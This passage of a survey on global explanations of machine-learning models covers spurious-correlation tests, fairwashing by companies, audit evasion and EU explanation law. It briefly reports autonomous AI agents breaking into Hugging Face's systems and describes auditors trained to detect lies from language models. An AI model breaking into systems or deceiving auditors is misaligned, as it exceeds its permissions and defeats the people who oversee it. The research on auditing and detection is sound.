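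Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten pairwise effects to the records of 14,199 patients. It had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). One of its 56 graphs showed asthma lowering the risk. A developer can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Doctors would have to decide by how much, because too few patients with asthma went without intensive care for the records to show it. Deleting the graph is safer than retraining without the asthma feature, because retraining could shift part of the effect to correlated features such as wheezing.

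The additive model also exposed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was nearly flat between 40 and 120, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero. In an interview with the medical journal NCMJ, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are statistically true but wrong for the intended use.

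A local explanation for a patient with asthma would have revealed the same fault, but somebody would have had to choose that patient. With the additive model, people who knew that asthma is dangerous could see the effect of every feature without choosing a patient first.

### Several rankings of one model

A developer can look through 56 graphs but not thousands, so many developers rely on a ranking of features. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers with experience of explanation tools. All ten used rankings based on the mean absolute value of each feature's scores, which usually came from SHAP.

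Seven of them returned for a second interview of about an hour. Each saw a model that predicted either whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year or a person's risk of dying. They said what the model had learned, how they would explain this to someone who was not a developer, and what they would do next to debug it. They answered once with the usual ranking and again after seeing three more:

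| Ranking by | What puts a feature near the top |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | A large influence on average |
| Range (highest score minus lowest) | A large influence on at least a few people |
| Typical range (95th percentile minus 5th) | A large influence on a sizeable group |
| Frequency in the top three | Often being one of a person's three most influential features |

In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value but was among the top three features for only 20% of people.

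Five participants used such disagreements to find new insights or a starting point for debugging. One traced the high average for capital gain to outliers. Another noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which suggested missing or mistyped entries. Three looked for features that ranked highly everywhere and became more confident in them.

Overall, though, the extra rankings made participants less certain that they understood the model. With one ranking, most had described the model by the few features at the top. With four, they could reasonably describe it in several ways, and one participant no longer knew which plot to trust. This doubt was justified, because each ranking reduces each feature's distribution of scores to one number. In the loan model, customer status has half the mean absolute Shapley value of income, but it is not the most influential feature for any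 applicant, so a ranking by how often each feature comes first would give it a score of zero.

Nobody scored the participants' answers, so the study does not show that they ended up with a more accurate view of the model. Participants worried about how long comparing rankings would take. One said people in industry are often so short of time that they might not explore the extra plots.

### Looking for planted faults

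Neither case shows how many faults the developers missed. To measure that, researchers plant a fault and see whether an explanation reveals it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a signal, such as a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. To check that a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes and counted how many switched. More than 85% switched in the faulty models, compared with fewer than 10% in the normal ones.

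The researchers tested heat maps, TCAV and a method that finds the training images with the most influence on a prediction. Only TCAV describes a whole class. When the researchers looked for a signal they knew about, heat maps and TCAV could reveal the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. Someone who does not know about the tag would test ordinary medical concepts instead, and TCAV's results for those did not differ significantly between normal and faulty models. The heat maps also wrongly highlighted the tag in models that did not use it.

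In a further experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
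| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who saw TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the faulty model. Among those who did not know what to look for, explanations lowered the rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt but not that they had found the fault.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown signals, and proposed a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. Even if an explanation contains a trace of the signal, a developer still has to notice it.

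An additive model has a graph for every input feature, so the asthma rule is visible whether or not anyone suspects it. An X-ray classifier's inputs are pixels, so the hospital tag has no graph of its own, and TCAV can reveal its influence only if someone thinks to test for it. Recent methods therefore try to generate the list of concepts automatically.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, did this for sound. They trained classifiers on clips in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Their method masks parts of each clip to find the moments that most affect the classifier's output. Six audio models describe those moments in words, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips. A concept counts if it is supported by the descriptions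 from at least three of the six audio models. The table compares these concepts with the classifier's recall, which is the share of clips it classified correctly, averaged over the target class and all others.

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
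| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The first four classifiers had learned to rely on the companion sound, and it appeared clearly in the explanations for three of them. The dog classifier did not rely on the clock, and its explanations correctly omitted it. Bolaños and colleagues also stress that companion sounds such as "laughter" did not appear in explanations of classifiers trained on clean clips. This is weaker evidence, because they had chosen the clean clips to exclude those sounds. The explanation of the clean applause classifier included "beep" and "explosion", which could have led a developer to look for a fault that did not exist. Nobody has yet tested whether developers who do not know about the planted sounds would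 pick them out of such a list.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches for faults in image classifiers without using human labels. It maps how concepts inside the network influence one another and flags those that strongly affect a class but are rarely active together with it. This search would miss a concept that accompanies the class in nearly every available image.

### Explanations compared with subgroup tests

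Bolaños and colleagues established the correct answers in their experiment by comparing recall on clips with and without the companion sound. This subgroup test doesn't require an explanation of the model, and it measures how much the fault harms recall. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers in a similar way. It takes examples that contain a cue associated with one label but belong to another class, and checks whether the model gives them the associated label more often than it does when the cue is absent.

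Testing subgroups requires somebody to suggest the cue and enough examples that break the pattern. In Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup data, for example, a sample of 1,000 posts would contain only about two posts on Christianity with the word "Posting". A developer would have to create more, perhaps by adding the word to other posts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy stays high.

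Checking accuracy on subgroups would not have revealed the asthma rule either, because the rule was true of the patients in the records. The mistake was using those records to decide who needed treatment, and the team noticed it because one program's output included the pattern as a rule.

In readable models with named features, explanations do reveal faults that nobody was looking for, but this is largely untested so far for images, sound and text. For these, a global explanation is most useful for suggesting possible faults. A developer who already suspects a particular fault should test for it directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they added the tag to images and counted how many predictions changed.

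### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model in order to learn about the thing it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation are not enough for this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world.
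2. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model.
3. A claim about a phenomenon's structure concerns its causes or mechanism.
4. Two models can make the same correct predictions by different internal means, and each can have a faithful explanation. One may work as the phenomenon does while the other does not.
5. Reliability and faithfulness are equally good for both models, so they cannot tell a scientist which of the two explanations describes the phenomenon.

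One example is a group of networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label a patient's left and right sides. These markers helped predict the diagnosis because the images of sick and healthy patients came from different sources. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

Any such check could miss other confounds. Suppose sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital. A network that detects the position would then give the same diagnosis on every available image as one that detects the disease. An image of a sick patient lying as healthy patients do would distinguish the two networks, but researchers would have to arrange for one, which they would do only if they already suspected the position.

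According to Oh and Jin, the argument still applies to models with known causes built in, because that knowledge comes from outside the model. They accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis if it fits existing theory or other evidence, or if an experiment can test it.

The pneumonia case supports Oh and Jin. The additive model predicted deaths well and its graphs described the model exactly, yet "asthma protects against pneumonia" is false. However, their argument shows only that reliability and faithfulness are not enough to establish that a claim is true. They can still count as evidence, since each new population on which a model succeeds rules out some confounds. Oh and Jin's conclusion is also about causes and mechanisms, while a scientist may only want to know how well one thing predicts another.

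### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even for questions about prediction, the answer can depend on the model. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a weighted sum of four features and trained several accurate models on them. The models' Shapley values differed, and some models reversed the order of the two least important features. The disagreement was mild, because the true values for those two were 24 and 25, and every model ranked the same two features at the top.

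In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) found a much larger effect in real cancer data. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regression models to tell tumours from normal tissue, varying the data split and the strength of regularisation, which penalises large weights. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of 100 splits with strong regularisation and in none with weak regularisation.

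A common remedy is to average the explanations of many models. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this, and HMGCS2 appeared in none of their 50-gene lists. For 43 of the researchers, the averaged list combined genes from strongly and weakly regularised models more fully than any single model they had trained, so it described a mixture whose accuracy nobody had tested.

Someone can also exploit this freedom by choosing, among equally good models, the one with the most convenient explanation. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measure the risk as:

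1 − the largest share of near-best models that agree in ranking some feature among their top k

If the most widely shared feature is in the top k for only 40% of models, the score is 0.6. Some manipulation is still possible at a score of 0, although Woźnica and colleagues say that none is. All the models might rank income in the top k while only half rank postcode there, and a lender could still choose a model from the other half.

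An explanation of a particular model can still be correct. A developer who is about to release one of Bensmail's models needs to know which genes that model uses, even if the other models use different ones. But a biologist who wants to know which genes matter in cancer cannot rely on the list from one model.

### Explanations as statistics

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) suggests treating an explanation like a mean or a median, as a number or set of numbers that summarises something too complex to take in. Such a summary is useful only if people know which question it answers. The graphs of an additive model show how a prediction changes with a feature, but not whether the model would discriminate against a group when used. For that, the paper recommends a fairness measure, and it recommends direct measures wherever they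 exist. This is good advice for known concerns, but the 1990s team did not know about the asthma problem, and so had no measure for it, until they read the rule.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, apply a similar idea to science. They start from a question about the world, check that the best possible model could help answer it, choose a summary that extracts the answer, estimate it from data and report the uncertainty. In their example, a researcher asks what mathematics grade to expect of students with a given grade in Portuguese. The researcher trains a neural network on all the available facts about the students, then averages its predictions over students with each Portuguese grade:

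answer(v) = average of the model's predictions for students whose Portuguese grade is v

This question has one correct answer, so differences between equally good models become part of the uncertainty. The confidence intervals are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20 and wide elsewhere, because few students have those other grades. The intervals are valid only if the learning algorithm would find the best possible model on average over many training sets, which nobody can test. The answer also describes only an association. It estimates the mathematics grade of a student who is good at Portuguese, but not the effect of giving that student more Portuguese lessons.

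## What global explanations do for auditors and regulators

Developers and scientists have good reason to want a correct explanation, because acting on a wrong one wastes their time, but a company under audit may prefer one that makes its model look good. The auditor, who might work for a regulator, a consultancy or a group of users, wants to know how the model treats people in general, but often depends on the company for evidence. An explanation is therefore useful in an audit only if the auditor can check it.

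### Checking local explanations from outside

Auditors can collect the local explanations that a company gives its customers and check whether they fit its decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how much data this takes. In their setting, the auditor receives a random sample of people and sees each person's features, the model's output, and the company's explanation, which consists of a region and a rule. The auditor cannot test the model on invented cases or look inside it.

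The auditor first chooses an error threshold, such as 10%. An explanation fails if its rule is wrong for at least that percentage of the people in its region. The auditor then estimates what share of all the company's explanations fail.

An auditor can test an explanation only on other people from the same region. If the sample contains none, the auditor cannot tell a correct explanation from an invented one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people in the smallest region. With much less data, every auditing method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. With enough data, it works to split the sample in two and test the explanations from one half on the people in the other.

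The table shows how quickly the task becomes impractical. The last row comes from their example of the three spheres.

| Region of the explanation | Share of the data | Average number of records drawn before one falls in the region |
|---|---|---|
| New customers in the loan model | 1/2 | 2 |
| Applicants identical to the refused one | 1/8 | 8 |
| One combination of thirty independent yes/no features, each "yes" half the time | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion |
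| A fairly accurate linear rule on the spheres, with 20 features | At most 1 in 1.16 billion | At least 1.16 billion |

A real audit would need more than one record per region to estimate an error rate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users who see only decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy. They are more optimistic about data with few features, where methods such as Anchors are designed to find large regions. Even there, passing the check only shows that the rules match the outputs, and the explanations could still mislead people in other ways.

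The proof describes the worst case and assumes that the auditor cannot choose the inputs. An auditor who can submit invented applications is in a better position. If 300 representative applications from a region all get the output that the rule predicts, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the rule is wrong for less than 1% of the region. However, this checks only one explanation, and a lender may give every customer a different one.

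A global surrogate is much easier to check than a local one because it covers everyone, so an auditor can test it on any record. With 1,000 random records, the auditor can estimate a fidelity of around 90% to within about two percentage points. But even a surrogate with high fidelity can mislead the auditor.

### The bail study

*How do I fool you?* tested whether high fidelity protects people from being misled. It used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each. The researchers first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit a new crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

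The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. They also built three surrogates for it. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one surrogate, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
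|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate A | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate B | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate C | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% is about one person, but the difference between the first and last rows is so large that it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The surrogates' fidelity was almost the same, so it cannot explain the difference either. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The reasons the students gave suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender.

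Students reached nearly the same verdict from surrogate A as from the model's own rules. A global explanation can therefore inform people well if its maker includes the features they care about. But a company can choose among several surrogates with similar fidelity, and an auditor has no reason to reject its choice based on fidelity alone.

The other six students could explore explanations with MUSE, which lets users pick the features that define subgroups. They could see, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to estimate a rate, but the result makes sense, because someone who can ask about race does not depend on the company to mention it.

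### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this kind of deception its name and showed that a program can do it systematically. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of rules that minimise:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable output. A higher β makes the program give more weight to looking fair and less to matching the model. In census data on income, the model's gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. LaundryML found a list of rules that agreed with the model on 91% of people but had a gap of 6 points. Gender ranked second in importance among the features for the model and last for the list.

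A lender could fairwash the loan model too. The model approves 75% of applicants with high income and 25% of those with low income. The rule "approve if debt is not high" approves half of each group. A lender accused of favouring people with high incomes could present this rule, truthfully report that it matches the model in 75% of cases, and appear to treat both groups equally.

Local explanations are no safer than global ones. LaundryML also searched for rules to explain individual decisions to 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. With β at its highest setting, it found rules for each woman that gave the same output as the model and showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

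Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, studied how much fidelity a company has to give up to look fair. They used four datasets, four kinds of complex model and four measures of unfairness, and looked for surrogates less than half as unfair as the model. For surrogates that were weighted sums of features, the results were:

| Dataset | Fidelity stayed above |
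|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 96% |
| Income | 92% |
| Credit card default | 90% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 81% |

In the credit card data, the models' gap between men and women was only 2 or 3 percentage points, so halving it changed very little. In the reoffending data, the gap between Black and white defendants was 24 to 28 points, and the explanations that hid half of it had the lowest fidelity.

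An auditor generally could not expose a misleading surrogate by testing it on people it was not designed for, because the balance between fidelity and unfairness was similar for them. Updating the model does not reliably expose the deception either. In one test on the income data, a surrogate that matched a neural network 95% of the time matched three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time, though the deception did not carry over for some combinations of models and fairness measures.

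High fidelity offers little protection against a surrogate that understates a gap between groups. A surrogate that disagrees with the model on 5% of each group can make the higher approval rate look 5 points lower and the lower one look 5 points higher. A gap of 15 points would then appear to be only 5, even though the surrogate's fidelity is 95%.

Auditors can use the same arithmetic to detect the deception. A surrogate can hide a gap only by making different mistakes for different groups. In the loan example, whenever the rule disagrees with the model, it either approves someone with low income or refuses someone with high income. An auditor who sorted the mistakes by income would notice this. Calculating the gap from the model's own outputs would be even simpler, and the auditor already needs those outputs to check fidelity.

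### Letting the auditor choose the explanation

An auditor who can query the model can train their own surrogate and decide which features to include. The company then no longer chooses the surrogate, but the auditor's is still only one of many that match the model about equally well.

In the 2021 study, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how different those surrogates can be. For a given level of fidelity, a program looks for the least and most unfair surrogates it can find. If even the least unfair one has about the same gap as the model, fairwashing will not work. If the range is wide, a surrogate that looks fair is weak evidence that the model is fair. For the loan model, the possible gaps between applicants with high and low incomes are:

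| Cases in which the surrogate matches the model | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0 points | 100 points |
| 7 of 8 | 25 points | 75 points |
| 8 of 8 | 50 points | 50 points |

On real data, the range was wider for income than for reoffending, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on the income data.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model is fair. The fairwashing results support this, although an explanation can still help an auditor decide what to measure.

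### Answers prepared for the audit

This section has so far assumed that the auditor sees the same model outputs that customers get. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that auditors usually have to announce an audit, which gives a company time to prepare a fairer model for the audit alone. A global explanation of that second model could be perfectly faithful to it and still mislead the auditor about how the company treats its customers.

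One study examined whether an auditor can use records with known correct answers to detect when a company is hiding a gap. To hide it, the company has to change some of the model's outputs, and many of the changed outputs will be wrong. The auditor measures the error rate on these records and becomes suspicious if it is higher than it should be for a model with unaltered outputs.

The auditor's records give no protection if the company knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, because it can then choose answers that are both plausible and fair. The records therefore have to stay secret. They also do not help if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, because the company can then make its outputs fairer without making them less accurate.

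Even when the auditor uses secret records, the company can change some answers undetected, because models make mistakes even without manipulation. Suppose a lender's model is wrong for 15% of people and the auditor tolerates an error rate of 20%. The lender can then change at least 5% of the model's answers without raising suspicion. If the two groups are the same size and the lender uses that 5% only to turn refusals into approvals in the disadvantaged group, that group's approval rate rises by 10 percentage points.

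In the experiments, which used census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, the simulated companies could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. Larger audits, with up to 5,000 records, revealed almost all of the gap when the task was to recognise whether someone was smiling, which models do with few errors. On the other tasks, the companies could still hide part of it.

### How much access an audit needs

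Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that the only way forward is to give auditors more access to the model. Companies resist this because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors gain from more access. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how many queries each auditor could make, how large it was, and how much of the model it could see. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's prediction. The next level added the score behind the prediction, and further levels added the activations of the model's internal layers, from last to first.

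In one task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was large enough. More access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the gap is defined by the model's outputs.

In another task, the simulated company sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to detect this. With predictions alone, the auditor did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), however many queries it made. Seeing the score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, seeing the last internal layer added another 0.06, and seeing the first added another 0.05. More data can therefore make up for limited access when an auditor estimates a gap, but not when it has to check from predictions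 alone whether the answers are genuine.

In a third task, the auditor had to detect false answers that researchers had instructed language models to give. With full access and the most data, it reached an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. More access can therefore make an audit look more reliable than it will be against a new kind of lie.

These figures will not transfer directly to a bank. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features, and the researchers could train their auditors on hundreds of models for which they knew the right answer. But the results suggest that a regulator should decide what an audit is for before deciding how much access to demand.

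When several models are equally accurate, a company can pick the one most convenient for it. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that auditors can't reliably catch this, even if they see the code and training data, unless the company also had to register in advance how it would choose a model.

Actual access can fall far short of what these researchers recommend. Goyal and colleagues report that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

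### What the law asks for

Legal duties to explain a model concern either the system as a whole or a decision about one person. The EU's AI Act contains both kinds. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, and Annex III lists eight areas in which a system can count as high-risk. One of them includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so the lender's model would normally be covered.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it properly. Annex IV sets out the technical documentation that the provider must prepare for the authorities, including the system's general logic and main design choices. In 2023, commenting on the draft Act, CERRE classed both as requirements for global explanations and criticised the draft for not requiring explanations of individual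 outputs.

The final Act added such a right in Article 86. People can ask an organisation for a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision and the role a high-risk system from Annex III played in it. The right applies when the organisation based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

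The duties in Article 13 and Annex IV did not yet apply in December 2026. The European Parliament adopted changes to the Act in June 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amending regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for other high-risk systems, mainly AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, apply from August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the changes as mostly cosmetic and a way of buying time. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, but it does not require an explanation of how the system works.

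Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so people may not be able to make much use of it before December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people who are subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) argue that the explanation required by Article 13 has to be global, because a company must inform people when it collects their data, before it has made any decision. Article 15 lets people ask for information later, which Chung and colleagues think probably calls for a local explanation.

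The EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the case about the refused phone contract, largely supports their reading of Article 15, since a general description of credit scoring would not have met the customer's right. The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

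When US lenders refuse credit, the notice giving their reasons also concerns a single decision. The rule that Chung and colleagues quote requires specific reasons, so lenders cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score or that the lender followed its internal policy.

### Which duties a global explanation can meet

| Duty | Who receives the explanation | Subject | Can a global explanation meet it? |
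|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use the system | Whole system | Partly; they also need instructions, limitations and test results |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Authorities | Whole system | Partly; the file also has to cover design and testing |
| GDPR, Article 13 | People whose data the company collects | Whole procedure | Yes, for the "logic involved", if they can understand it |
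| GDPR, Article 15 | A person who asks | How the company used that person's data | Only together with the facts of the case |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | The system's role and the decision | Only the part about the system's role |
| US credit notice | A refused applicant | The reasons for the refusal | Not on its own |

CERRE mentions other duties in EU law to explain a system as a whole. For example, the Digital Services Act and the rules on how online platforms treat businesses require an explanation of a system's "main parameters". A global explanation suits these duties well.

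An exact global explanation can also help a lender meet its duties to individual applicants, because the lender can apply it to an applicant's record to find the reason for a refusal. An approximate surrogate may give the wrong reason even when it predicts the right decision. For the refused applicant, a notice based on "approve if income is high" would give low income as the reason, when the real reason was high debt. A lender that has only an approximate global explanation needs to explain each refusal separately.

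None of these duties specifies how faithful an explanation has to be. Chung and colleagues criticise the AI Act for setting no concrete threshold for transparency and warn that compliance could become a box-ticking exercise. In the 2019 paper, Aïvodji and colleagues say that dishonest companies could exploit the lack of a legal definition of a valid explanation.

A minimum fidelity would not close the loophole, since misleading surrogates can score above 90%. A more useful rule would require companies to report a surrogate's mistakes separately for each protected group, in both directions, and let the authority choose which features the explanation must include. The authority would also need to run its own queries. Article 74 of the AI Act gives it a basis for this by entitling market surveillance authorities to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems and, under stricter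 conditions, to their source code. To check whether customers get the same answers as it does, the authority could compare the model's outputs with decisions the company sent out before it knew about the audit.
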